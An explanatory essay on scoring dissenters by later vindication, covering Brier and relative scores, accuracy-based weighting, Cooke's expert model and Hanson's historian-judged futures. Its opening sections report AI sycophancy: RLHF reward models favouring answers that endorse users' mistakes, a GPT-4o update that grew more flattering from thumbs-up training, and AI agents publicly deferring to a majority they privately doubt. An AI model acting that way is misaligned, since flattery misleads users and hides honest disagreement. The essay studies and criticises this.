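# Scoring dissent by whether it was later proven right

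## What it means to score dissent by whether it was later proven right

Dissent is a stated disagreement with the consensus at the time. The consensus is the opinion (or the probability) that most informed people hold. A dissenter is vindicated when later evidence or later agreement shows that they were right. People commonly use vindication to identify valuable dissent. They ask who correctly predicted an event, and they listen to that person more closely the next time. Developers of AI systems have a more formal reason to want such a label, because they train models on scores and need a source for those scores.

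### Why anyone wants a label

Disagreement takes a group's time and strains goodwill whether or not it is useful, and a good share of it is trolling or noise. A manager who rewards low conflict will hear less of the noise, but will also stop hearing the objections that matter. Useful dissent is already scarce in workplaces. Wang and Kuang (2026), in *Beyond One User and One Model*, point out that challenging a colleague's interpretation carries a steep personal risk, especially in hierarchical teams. They suggest that software routinely raise the objection so that no team member has to take that risk.

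Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, measured what silence costs in teams of AI agents, on a task that a team solves only if its members share their private clues. The researchers asked each agent for its answer in private as well as in front of the team, and counted how often an agent that disagreed with the majority went along with it in public. Agents with an instruction to value cohesion went along more often than agents with an instruction to answer honestly. The more the agents withheld, the less the discussion improved on a plain majority vote. A formula in the paper gives the share of disagreements that a team can afford to suppress:

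c* = γ / (γ + a)

γ is the net rate at which agents who meet dissent move from wrong answers to right ones, and a is the rate at which agents who publicly go along with the majority come to privately accept its answer. If γ is 0.2 and a is 0.3, a correct minority can win over a wrong majority only while agents suppress fewer than 40% of their disagreements. Suppression was only part of the problem, since forcing agents to always state their own view increased the gain from discussion for only one of the four models the researchers tried.

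Reinforcement learning can build the same pressure into a single model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how developers give the model a prompt, rate its replies, and adjust it to make highly rated replies more likely. The rating is the reward, and training reinforces whatever habits raise it. When the reward is based on human approval, one such habit is agreeing with people, which researchers call sycophancy. In April 2025 OpenAI released a GPT-4o update trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company found the model noticeably more sycophantic and concluded that the clicks had probably contributed.

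Approval favours agreement over truth on a large minority of questions where the user is mistaken. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) used factual questions in which the user leans towards a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models, which are programs trained to predict human preferences. The endorsing replies earned the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. Selecting the top-scoring reply from larger pools increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others.

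Users can also give a more accurate model lower ratings. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), a model instructed to put accuracy above agreement kept to the truth under repeated pushback 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the same model without the instruction. Participants in two user studies nevertheless found the instructed version less respectful and less satisfying to work with. A developer who trained on satisfaction would select against the more reliable version.

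This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop measuring what people chose it for once they make it a target. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, as OpenAI notes, so it is useful as a diagnostic. Once it becomes a training signal, the model can avoid it by making fewer mistakes or by flattering more. Rewarding all disagreement would fail in the same way, because a model could earn the reward by disagreeing with everything. Protecting useful dissent therefore requires a way to recognise it, and a later verdict is attractive because it doesn't depend on whether the audience liked the objection.

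### The procedure

Scoring by vindication takes four steps:

1. Record the claim, with its date, next to the consensus on that date.
2. Wait.
3. Settle the claim as true or false by a rule stated beforehand. This is the claim's resolution.
4. Reward the person or model that made the claim, or give more weight to what they say now.

The forecasting site Metaculus routinely does something close to this. Forecasters assign probabilities to questions, and the site timestamps each forecast and scores everyone once the question resolves. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a "Peer score" that compares each forecaster with all the others on the same question, with the scores on each question summing to zero. On many tournament questions, the site also hides the crowd's forecast for an initial period, because people could otherwise earn decent scores by copying it.

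Most vindication is less orderly. In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews went to a conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He wrote in Vox that he was dismayed by how much people there talked about the dangers of AI. Eleven years later, in *The AI people have been right a lot*, he called his dismissal a mistake and wrote that he now trusts the people who made those early predictions far more. He admits this is "a blunt heuristic". Nobody had written down in 2015 what would count as the worriers being right, and he now gives more credit to a whole community whose members, by his own account, disagree about a great deal.

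Dissenters can be compared more exactly with a numerical measure such as the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Suppose the consensus gives an event a 10% chance and a dissenter gives it 60%. If the event happens, the dissenter scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 and the consensus scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81. If it doesn't happen, the dissenter scores 0.36 and the consensus scores 0.01. In either case, the dissenter's relative score is the difference between the two scores.

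The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters expect to do best by stating the probability they believe. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines this formally. Let S(P, Q) be the expected score for someone who believes Q and announces P, where higher is better. The rule is proper if S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q) for every P, and strictly proper if only announcing Q achieves that maximum.

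Some scoring rules look reasonable but reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. One that Metaculus discusses scores forecasters by the probability they gave to whatever happened. Asked whether a fair die will show a six, a forecaster who says 17% can expect 0.72 under this rule, while one who says 5% can expect 0.80. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, the honest forecaster does better, with an expected score of about 0.14 against 0.15. This matters for dissent because the faulty rule rewards exaggeration. Someone who is 60% sure of an unpopular claim would get the best expected score by announcing 100%.

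### Four senses of "proven right"

The third step is harder than it looks, since people mean at least four things when they say that someone was proven right.

"Proven right" may mean that a predicted event happened. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 report *Situational Awareness* drew skepticism for forecasting very fast growth in AI, including $520 billion of infrastructure investment in 2026. Matthews puts the actual pace at $650–700 billion. Even here, the result depends on how the claim is worded. Aschenbrenner passes if the claim was "at least $520 billion" but fails if it was "within 10% of $520 billion". The scoring rule therefore needs to be stated beforehand.

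They may mean that experts came round. Matthews's change of mind is an example of this, but he is one informed sceptic, and a new consensus would require most of the field to change its mind too. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) proposes that users be able to tell whether an AI system has revised its view for reasons or to appease them. The reason for a change matters with experts too. If they change their minds after a new experiment, that is much stronger evidence for the dissenter than if they do so because their funders did.

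A third possibility is that somebody reversed a decision. Before the GPT-4o release, some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company launched anyway because the test numbers looked good and trial users liked the model. It began withdrawing the update within days and later said that launching had been the wrong call. But none of the testers had explicitly flagged sycophancy in that round of testing, and some were more worried about tone and style, so the reversal supports their doubts about launching more than any diagnosis of the problem.

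Finally, people may mean that the dissenter's argument was sound, whatever happened next. Suppose everyone in a room gives a fair die a 5% chance of showing a six, except one person who counts the faces and says 17%. Five times in six, the die shows another number and the room gets the better Brier score for that roll. The dissenter still had the better argument, and would almost certainly have the better average score after a few hundred rolls. For the same reason, Metaculus cautions that scores on individual questions are not very informative.

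A machine can check fairly well whether an event happened. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) argues that settling a past event is closer to fact-checking than to forecasting, since the system only has to find the evidence and compare it with the criteria. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), AI agents settled 1,499 questions. A human expert then settled a random 100 of them again and found four errors, for an estimated error rate of 4.9%. Two of the errors were wrong yes-or-no answers, and in the other two the system had answered a question that it should have annulled. That is good enough for many purposes, but the system had also written the questions with resolution in mind, and few historical dissenters worded their claims that way.

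Soundness can be checked in some fields and hardly at all in others. Shapira and colleagues mention unit tests, which run code to see whether it behaves as it should, and proof checkers, which verify a mathematical proof line by line. A mathematician who dissents with a formal proof can have it checked almost at once. No comparable checker exists for an argument that a merger will fail or that a drug trial addressed the wrong question, and an AI judge can only add another opinion.

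When dissent is judged by later expert opinion or a later decision, a machine can establish little more than what the experts thought or what was decided. It can tally a survey of experts once somebody has decided who counts as one, and it can find the date on which a company withdrew a product. The experts' or the company's reasons are harder to recover, and the value of the vindication depends on them. Some disagreements will also never be resolved. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* describes conflicts of value in which people differ partly over which facts matter, and no later fact can settle those.

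### How often dissent is right

A dissenter's vindication is hard to interpret without the base rate, which is the share of dissenting claims of that kind that turn out to be right. This share is probably low for most kinds of claim. In *Best Case Contrarians*, the economist Robin Hanson observes that over many topics accuracy is highest at the median opinion and falls towards the extremes, so contrarians need a reason to think their own case is an exception.

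A low base rate also means that even a fairly good reviewer can approve more wrong claims than right ones. If 50 of 1,000 dissenting claims are right, a reviewer who recognises 80% of the right ones and mistakenly approves 10% of the others will approve 40 right claims and 95 wrong ones. Fewer than a third of the approved claims are then right.

Dissenters who are never proven right are not necessarily foolish. Hanson argues that if success brings large gains and failure does little harm, we should expect most contrarian attempts to fail, though most can still be worth making. A one-in-ten chance of winning twenty times the stake is a good bet, but a label based on vindication would classify the bettor as not valuable nine times in ten.

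### Four positions

One view is that dissenters should earn credit when their claims come true. Hanson (1995) argued for something like this in *Could Gambling Save Science?*, saying that academic institutions tend to reward popularity over being right and proposing a market-based alternative. Another view is that a later, better-informed consensus should decide. In *Shoulda-Listened Futures*, Hanson proposes paying historians a century or two from now to judge how much attention neglected work deserved.

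People who favour process scoring judge a dissenter by the evidence and reasoning available at the time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, leans this way in *The Correct Contrarian Cluster* (2009), where he says that he mostly relies on analysing the actual arguments and that outside indicators "should be spice, not meat". The remaining position is that dissent is valuable for its effect on the group, even when the dissenter is wrong. Similarly, Wang and Kuang want software to show teams counter-themes and outlying data because teams agree too quickly with a tidy summary.

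Much of the disagreement between these positions is about matters of fact. If vindication usually takes decades, a scorer must decide how to treat claims that are still unresolved, and a learning system may be unable to wait for its reward. Training on resolved forecasts helps only if accuracy on questions that resolve quickly carries over to those that resolve slowly. Scoring from memory is also unreliable, because people mostly remember the dissenters who were proven right. When several people dissented at once, the scorer must divide the credit among them.

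Dissenters may change what they say once they know how they will be scored. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objected that naming the opinions he took as signs of good judgement invited posers to adopt them. A warning can also change the outcome it predicts. If OpenAI had listened to its testers and held the update back, there would have been no public failure to prove them right.

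## The case for weighting dissenters by past accuracy

Outcome scoring gives more influence to dissenters whose earlier claims proved more accurate. People who disagree about who reasons well can usually still agree on whether an event happened, so no one has to judge the quality of a dissenter's reasoning. Ordinary debate rarely tests claims this way. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, point out that "might happen" could mean a 10% chance or a 90% chance. If the prediction fails, the person who made it can say that it almost came true, or that it still will. A tournament that asks for a number and sets a deadline leaves much less room for vague claims and excuses.

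Past accuracy also gives unpopular people a way to be taken seriously, and the usual alternatives, such as credentials and prominence, are poor guides to who will be right. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) lists 89 correlations between forecasters' performance and measures that might predict it. Education's correlation with accuracy was 0.13 in one study and 0.03 in another. For the h-index, which measures how much an academic publishes and how often others cite it, the correlations were 0.15 and zero. Experts in high demand as advisers and media guests tended to be more overconfident. Accuracy on other questions was a better guide, with correlations between 0.36 and 0.75 in the studies that used Brier scores. A forecaster without credentials can build a record of accuracy as easily as a professor can. One of the top performers in the Good Judgment Project,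 a large forecasting experiment, was a pharmacist who said she didn't know a lot about international affairs.

### The relative score

Raw accuracy is the wrong measure for dissenters, because anyone can score well by agreeing with everybody else. In a study of 175 forecasters that Atanasov and Himmelstein describe, those who stayed closer to the crowd's average had better Brier scores, with a correlation of 0.66. That is natural if the crowd is usually about right, but it doesn't help anyone decide whom to believe when someone disagrees with the crowd.

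The relative score is the consensus's Brier score minus the dissenter's, so a forecaster who copies the consensus scores zero. Forecasting researchers use a version called "Delta Brier", which compares each forecast with the consensus at the same moment.

To see what the score rewards, let c be the consensus probability, p the dissenter's probability, and q the true chance of the event. Let x be the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Then:

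relative score = (c − x)² − (p − x)²

The consensus's expected Brier score is q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c², which rearranges to (c − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is the consensus's error, and the second is luck that nobody could have predicted. The dissenter's expected score has the same luck term, so it cancels when we subtract:

expected relative score = (c − q)² − (p − q)²

A dissenter whose forecast p equals the true chance q has an expected score of (c − q)², where c is the consensus forecast. Any other dissenter has a positive expected score if their forecast is closer to q than c is.

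The formula also penalises exaggeration. Suppose the consensus is 10% and the true chance is 30%. On average, a dissenter who says 30% gains 0.04 per question, and one who says 50% breaks even. One who says 100% loses 0.45, even though they were right that the consensus was too low.

But the score is very noisy. With c = 0.1 and p = q = 0.3, the dissenter gains 0.32 when the event happens and loses 0.08 when it doesn't. The mean is 0.04 and the standard deviation is about 0.18. Over n independent questions, the standard error of the average (its typical distance from the true mean) is 0.18/√n. The dissenter needs about 84 resolved dissents for the mean to be two standard errors above zero. At one a month this would take seven years, and the consensus would get the better score on about seven questions in ten. Even after 84 cases, roughly half of such dissenters would, by chance, have an average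 score below that threshold.

Judging a dissenter who is exactly right takes 16q(1 − q)/(c − q)² cases, where q is the true chance and c is the consensus estimate. Large disagreements therefore need far fewer cases. If the consensus is 10% and the true chance is 60%, 16 cases are enough, but if the true chance is 15%, it takes more than 800. The cases also have to be independent. Ten predictions that all follow from one opinion about interest rates are closer to one case than to ten.

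A long run of positive relative scores would be good evidence that a contrarian is the kind of exception Hanson describes in *Best Case Contrarians*, but few people have had the chance to build such a record.

### Turning a record into a weight

A group doesn't have to wait for 84 cases before it listens to someone. It can shift influence a little after every question. The best-known way to do this is with exponential weights:

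weight ∝ exp(−η × total Brier score so far)

Everyone starts with the same weight, and the group's forecast is the weighted average. The constant η (eta) sets how quickly a bad score reduces a forecaster's weight. If we treat the consensus as one of the forecasters, the ratio of the dissenter's weight to the consensus's is exp(η × the dissenter's total relative score). If η = 0.5 and the dissenter gains the expected 0.04 per question, the dissenter holds 55% of their combined weight after ten questions and 84% after 84 questions.

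This method mathematically guarantees that, with η = 0.5 and N forecasters who answer every question, the group's total Brier score will exceed that of its best member by at most 2 ln N. For 1,000 forecasters, that is about 14 points in total, or 0.014 per question over 1,000 questions. The guarantee holds whatever the outcomes are and doesn't require judging anyone's reasoning. But each question must resolve before the group updates the weights, and the bound is only relative to the best forecaster on those same questions and doesn't extend to other kinds of questions.

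The claim that matters often won't be settled soon enough to help. Roger Cooke's classical model, which analysts have used to combine expert opinion on nuclear safety and volcanic eruptions, therefore tests the experts on other questions from their field. The analyst knows the answers to these questions or will learn them soon, but the experts don't know them. For each question, an expert typically gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time.

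*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) explains how the model turns these answers into weights. Each expert gets a score for statistical accuracy, which is roughly the probability of missing at least that badly if the expert's stated probabilities were right. If seven of ten true values fall outside an expert's 90% ranges, that probability is about 1 in 110,000. Each expert also gets a score for informativeness, which is higher for narrower ranges, so that nobody can do well by giving ranges too wide to miss. The weight is based on the product of the two scores, and experts whose statistical accuracy falls below a cutoff get no weight. An expert who dissents on how fast an ice sheet will melt could therefore gain influence long before anyone knows the answer.

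In *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, Budescu and Chen (2014) weight people by how much they improve the group's forecasts. They score the crowd's average forecast on a scale from 0 to 100, then score it again with one person left out. The difference, averaged over the questions that person answered, is their contribution. Only people with positive contributions get any weight on new questions, and those with larger contributions get more weight.

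Suppose nine people give an event a 10% chance and a tenth gives it 60%, which raises the average to 15%. If the event happens, the tenth person has raised the crowd's score from 19 to about 28. If it doesn't, they have lowered it from 99 to about 98. On average, they help the crowd if the true chance is above 12.5%, but their own relative score is positive only if that chance is above 35%. The contribution score therefore gives credit to someone who exaggerates but still moves the crowd in the right direction.

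A contribution score is better for assigning weights than for awarding prizes, because forecasters can raise their scores by misreporting what they believe. If nine people's forecasts average 10% and the tenth person believes the chance is 20%, the tenth can maximise their expected contribution by announcing 100%, which brings the group's average to 19%. Budescu and Chen's volunteers had little reason to do this, since their only explicit incentive was a leaderboard for participation and accuracy.

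### Tests against equal weighting

A plain average is the natural alternative to all of these methods. It is easy to compute and surprisingly hard to beat. Weights will nearly always look good on the questions used to set them, so the useful tests are on other questions.

Budescu and Chen tested several kinds of weights on forecasts of 104 current events by the 420 volunteers who had answered at least ten questions. They set the weights for each event using all the other events. The plain average scored 83.7 out of 100. Weighting by contribution raised this to 88.3, closing 28% of the gap to a perfect score. Most of the improvement came from dropping people with negative contributions, since a plain average of the remaining 220 closed 17% of the gap.

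Weights based on each person's own past accuracy did worse than no weights at all, scoring only 77.4. Budescu and Chen attribute this to the high correlation among forecasters' errors. Almost everyone does well on some questions and badly on others, so raw scores barely distinguish the people who know more. The volunteers also chose which questions to answer, which would have raised the scores of anyone who picked easy ones. According to slides from the Good Judgment Project, the contribution method weights "people who have knowledge against the crowd". This is the strongest evidence that a track record should measure dissent specifically rather than accuracy in general.

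The advantage held up on 90 new events, with Budescu and Chen updating the weights after each one. The weighted forecast beat the plain average on 71 of them, though it did worse on the economic questions as a group. They also tested the method on 13 years of professional forecasts collected by the European Central Bank. For inflation, contribution weights closed only 7% of the gap. For economic growth, spreading the probability evenly over every possible range beat both the plain and the weighted average. A good relative score shows only that someone did better than the crowd, which means little on subjects the crowd knows almost nothing about.

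In 2011, IARPA, a US agency that funds research for the intelligence services, started a much larger effort, a tournament between five research programmes. The teams answered more than 200 forecasting questions on subjects such as oil prices and changes of leadership. Tetlock and Mellers's team, the Good Judgment Project, won. Tetlock and colleagues report that its best methods beat the plain average of a control group by 60% and the other teams by 40%.

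Not all of this is due to track records. Tetlock and colleagues estimated that recruiting and keeping better forecasters added roughly 10%, training about 10%, working in teams or prediction markets about 10%, and better ways of combining the forecasts 35%. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* explains that the project's algorithm gave more weight to people who did better on various measures, then pushed the result towards 0% or 100%. The 35% figure covers both steps, so the weights alone could have contributed much less.

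The project's better evidence for track records comes from its "superforecasters". Each year it moved the top 2% of forecasters into elite teams. Their scores didn't fall back towards the average the following year, as some experts the project consulted had expected, which suggests that they hadn't mostly been lucky. But the project had also given them talented teammates and a flattering title, and Tetlock and colleagues concede that they don't know how well the same people would have done without the title. Among the project's forecasters more broadly, Atanasov and Himmelstein report correlations of 0.37 and 0.44 between rankings in one season and the next, so one season's ranking accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in the next season's.

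Popular accounts have exaggerated the results further. AI Impacts quotes a claim that the project did 25 or 30% better than a prediction market of professional analysts who had classified information. Many people have taken this to mean that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review of the available studies, calls that a misconception, because the figure comes from the project's best method of combining forecasts. The review found few good comparisons. In the best of them, skilled forecasters and health professionals did about equally well.

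Researchers have argued longest over Cooke's model. According to Colson and Cooke, the decision analyst Robert Clemen was the first to ask whether its advantage over equal weights would hold on new questions. He removed one test question at a time, set the weights from the rest, and checked the forecast for the removed question. Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily happen by chance. Lin and Cheng extended the analysis and found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but no significant difference across 40.

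Cooke objects that removing one question at a time is biased against his method. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, another gives it 20%, and it has landed on each side equally often. The experts deserve equal weight, and together they give heads a 50% chance. Removing one tail gives the expert who favours heads four times the weight of the other, which lowers the combined chance of tails to 32%, even though the removed tail is the toss to be predicted. Removing a head likewise lowers the combined chance of heads to 32%. Over ten tosses, this makes the combined forecast look about 100 times less likely to be right than it was.

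Colson and Cooke instead set the weights on 80% of the test questions and check them on the remaining 20%, averaging over every way of making the split. On that test, Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the comparison to 49 studies with 530 experts, and Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 42 of them. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of a result that lopsided would be about 1 in 5 million.

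The size of the improvement is harder to judge. The weighted forecasts were slightly worse on statistical accuracy, with an average score of 0.43 against 0.54, and did better overall because their ranges were narrower. A user who cares mostly about avoiding overconfidence might not want that trade. Cooke and colleagues also compared single best estimates. They report that using Cooke's weights to combine the experts' full probability distributions gave a 65% improvement over averaging the experts' middle estimates. Combining the same distributions with equal weights gave a 46% improvement, so most of the gain comes from asking experts for their uncertainty, and the weights add a further improvement of about 13%.

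Cooke and colleagues established that experts differ in statistical accuracy by more than chance. They shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times, so that each imaginary expert received a random mixture of real experts' answers. If the differences between experts were just noise, the real panels should have looked like the shuffled ones. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average statistical accuracy was higher than in 95% of the shuffles, whereas chance would produce only two or three such studies.

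Even so, a few test questions are an unreliable basis for choosing which experts to hear. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions, the researchers recomputed the weights for every possible selection of 13 questions. Eight experts received weight under at least one selection, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to one. Cooke and colleagues accept that their tests validate the method, not any particular set of weights. The choice of test questions could therefore determine whether a dissenter's view gets any weight.

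### Looking for correct contrarians

Most dissenters have never entered a tournament or sat a calibration test. In his 2009 essay on correct contrarians, Yudkowsky suggested looking instead at where they stood on controversies that he considered settled. He imagined polling ten thousand educated people on a long list of contrarian views and looking for clusters. Some people probably hold unpopular opinions because they like unpopular opinions, so someone who thinks explosives brought down the World Trade Center may also be more likely to believe in homeopathy. He wanted to find the people who reach unpopular opinions by working through the evidence.

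Yudkowsky proposed identifying accurate dissenters with three anchor questions whose answers he regarded as certain. His answers were atheism, the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics (in which every possible result of a measurement occurs in some branch of reality), and the rejection of philosophical zombies (imaginary beings physically identical to us but without consciousness). He said that if people who got all three right were unusually likely to believe in cold fusion, he would look into it more seriously.

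Weighting dissenters by past accuracy works only if people who are right about one subject are more likely to be right about another. The blogger Scott Alexander asked whether there is a general factor of correctness, like the general factor of intelligence, which is the tendency of people who do well on one kind of mental test to do well on others. His example was the theory that people lived in the Americas before the Clovis culture. Archaeologists once considered this theory fringe and now think it is probably true. If such a factor exists, an economist who believed the theory when it was unpopular deserves a little more attention on economics.

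Alexander saw several ways to find a factor like this by mistake. People who always defer to experts would get most answers right, so he would score only departures from expert opinion, as the relative score does. The factor might also just be intelligence or education. Or the correlation might come entirely from people at the bottom of the scale, such as those with delusions, who are wrong about many things at once. That wouldn't show that anyone is unusually right across many topics.

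Some evidence suggests that good judgement carries over modestly from one subject to another. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that, in Tetlock's earlier research on political experts, experts' calibration inside their specialty had a correlation of 0.39 with their calibration outside it. Budescu and Chen found positive correlations between people's contributions in all five of the subjects they compared, including business and military affairs. Among the European Central Bank's forecasters, however, 41% made a positive contribution on either inflation or growth but not on both. In *How generalizable is good judgment?*, Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) gave superforecasters laboratory tests of other kinds of judgement, such as whether their answers were logically consistent, and the superforecasters did as well as or better than the comparison groups on every test. These findings don't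 come close to showing that a person's view about quantum mechanics is informative about the economy.

Readers of Yudkowsky's essay also criticized the anchors. One asked how someone who couldn't follow the mathematics could treat many-worlds as certain when many physicists who could follow it disagreed. Yudkowsky answered that an anchor only has to be true, and that it is up to respondents to reach it, whether by doing the mathematics or by trusting the right physicists. But this assumes that many-worlds is true, which was the point in dispute. Another reader, who had spent years studying interpretations of quantum theory, replied that Yudkowsky had overlooked alternatives and that it was still hard to say what counts as a world under many-worlds. If an anchor is wrong, the poll will pick out people who share the pollster's mistake. Yudkowsky himself saw that his three anchors were rather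 abstract and had little in common with a subject like nutrition, but that adding more varied ones would raise the risk that one of them was false.

Keeping some of the anchors secret would stop posers from copying the published answers, but then outsiders couldn't check whether those anchors are any good. One of Alexander's thought experiments suggests a better design. In 2005, a pollster asks economists from two rival schools about pre-Clovis settlement, which is still an open question, and archaeologists settle it in 2015. Nobody can copy an answer that doesn't exist yet, and the anchor no longer depends on the pollster's opinion, but the test takes ten years.

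## The case for letting a later consensus decide

Many disputes are never settled by an event that anyone can check. Nobody can rerun 2020 to learn how many lives a national mask mandate would have saved, and no deadline will settle whether a neglected theory deserved more attention. Even the pre-Clovis question closed because archaeologists changed their minds, not because of an event on a date set in advance. Some people therefore propose scoring dissenters against what informed people later think.

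Later judges have seen evidence that didn't exist during the dispute, know what became of each line of work, and usually have no job or reputation that depends on the answer. In *Intellectual Prestige Futures*, Hanson accepts that people in the distant future will understand our world less well than we do, but he expects them to know much better which ideas proved fruitful and to have better tools for tracing who influenced whom. Universities today judge researchers by publications, grants and invitations, and dissenters tend to have fewer of these whether or not they are right.

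### Paying future historians

Hanson has proposed two ways of paying future historians to judge today's work. In *Shoulda-Listened Futures*, his intended customers are people who believe that the world overlooked their contribution. The scheme would work like this:

1. An author pays about $20 to enter a work. Half of this goes towards a possible evaluation, and half supports a betting market on the result.
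2. A fund invests the money for a century or two. At 3% a year after inflation, $1 becomes about $19 in 100 years. At 6%, it becomes about $339.
3. Historians draw 1% of the works at random and evaluate only those. At the 3% return, they can spend nearly $20,000 on each one.
4. In the meantime, traders bet on the verdict that each work would receive if the historians drew it. The price gives the author a forecast of that verdict today.

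Because nobody knows which works the historians will draw, traders have a reason to forecast the verdict on all of them.

Historians who felt grateful for the funding might give everyone top marks, so Hanson would make them share out a fixed total. When authors submit their works, the organisers record how much attention each has received, using measures such as where it appeared and how often others cited it. The historians can move attention between works but can't add to the total. If three papers have received 70, 25 and 5 units, historians who think the third deserved 40 must take 35 from the other two. Hanson asks them to choose the division that would have brought the world to valuable truths soonest, and to apply their own values rather than ours.

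In Hanson's other design, traders would buy assets that pay according to how historians eventually rank a researcher, and universities could consult the prices when hiring. The historians would rate how influential each researcher should have been if colleagues had chosen more fairly whom to listen to. Influence in the wrong direction might count against someone. Hanson also suggests that the payment needn't rise evenly with rank. If it rose steeply near the top, an asset tied to a researcher with a small chance of being outstanding could be worth more than one tied to a reliably average researcher, which would help dissenters with improbable ideas.

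*More Academic Prestige Futures* explains how the prices might change behaviour now. If a department kept hiring people whom the market rated poorly, outsiders could ask why its members weren't buying those people's assets and making a profit. Researchers would be tempted to bid up their own prices, but other traders would expect this and bet against them.

The long wait weakens this pressure. Few traders will live to collect on the historians' verdict, so most can profit only by selling to someone else. They therefore need to forecast the opinion of the next decade's traders, who may share today's prejudices. The historians' verdict still determines the final payout, but the market could undervalue a dissenter for a lifetime before then.

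### The pilot that nobody has run

Both designs need historians' verdicts to reflect more than personal taste. Hanson proposes testing this by giving historians papers that are already one or two centuries old and asking them to reallocate the attention those papers received. Several groups would do this independently to show how closely their answers agree and in which subjects. Repeating the exercise a decade or two later would show how much the verdicts change.

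Nobody appears to have run this pilot. Foresight Institute's *Reforming Academic Incentives*, a workshop plan by Hanson and several others, estimated that the expert analysis might take six professors six years and cost $5 million. The plan lists finding a way to rate past progress as a test still to pass, and calls the idea "more worth trying than known to work". One of Hanson's readers suggested a cheaper substitute, measuring how much space encyclopedias give each person. But that space reflects the attention people ended up with, and the historians would have to say where that attention was misplaced.

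The betting mechanism has been tried on a very small scale. In *What the First Foresight Experiment Taught Us About Predicting Clément's Movie Taste*, Kleros describes sixteen markets on how the company's chief technology officer would rate films. Five paid out on his actual ratings. The trial tested the software but provides little evidence about historians.

*Predicting the Past* (Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test of historians that is easier to score. Historians would predict the contents of closed archives, or compete to predict the contents of newly released documents they haven't read. One historian, for example, concluded that Britain's First World War debts to the United States effectively stopped mattering in 1940. Archives on both sides of the Atlantic later showed that the debts caused diplomatic tension for decades. Tournaments like these could identify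 historians who are good at inferring facts. Hanson's historians would also have to agree on which facts were worth knowing, and that may be harder.

### Predicting other forecasters

Policymakers can't wait a century for a verdict. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, therefore use other forecasters as the judges. The organisers recruit people with strong track records, divide them into two teams that can't communicate, and ask each person to predict the other team's median forecast. The closer they get, the more they earn:

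prize = a − b(f − m)²

Here f is the person's forecast, m is the other team's median, and a and b are constants that set the size of the prize. The judges are contemporaries, so this method lacks the benefit of hindsight, but it still relies on the idea that a well-informed group's opinion can stand in for a missing answer.

A prize for agreement encourages people to agree on an easy answer. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win only if their answers match, so agreement on any of the three numbers is stable, because nobody gains by being the only one to change. Suppose that Anna always does the serious modelling, and that Bob and Charlie know somebody in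 the group does. If they expect serious modelling to lead everyone to the same number, their best choice is to do it too. Because the prize rewards only matching, the method relies on Anna's good faith to connect the answer with the truth.

The first study tested the method on questions whose answers later became known. In June 2021, 1,284 people forecast ten end-of-month outcomes, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the temperature in Sydney. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups, which were told that prizes would go to the forecasters closest to the real outcomes, to those closest to a panel of superforecasters, or to people drawn by lottery. Seventeen superforecasters answered the same questions. The table shows each group's median error, in standard deviations from the lottery group's average, so lower numbers are better.

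| Basis for the prize | People | Error of middle estimates | Error across the full range of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Real outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters' answers | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Real outcomes (superforecasters) | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

People who tried to match the superforecasters did about as well on middle estimates as people who tried to match reality, and slightly worse across the full range. This is encouraging, but anyone could look up recent figures for the questions, and few people would have held a strong minority view on a topic like the temperature in Sydney.

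The second study covered questions that can't be resolved. In the summer of 2020, two teams of experienced forecasters, 22 people in the final sample, estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year under each of 13 policies. The two teams ranked the policies by lives saved in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. They expected a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save the most lives, over 40,000.

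Close agreement between the teams didn't guarantee accuracy. The forecasters' median estimate of total deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and the United States reported just under 379,000. Later research supported their low ranking of a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people. But they ranked the stay-at-home order as the best single policy, and several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders. Karger and colleagues point out that those studies mostly covered less strict orders.

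### When a forecaster knows something the judges don't

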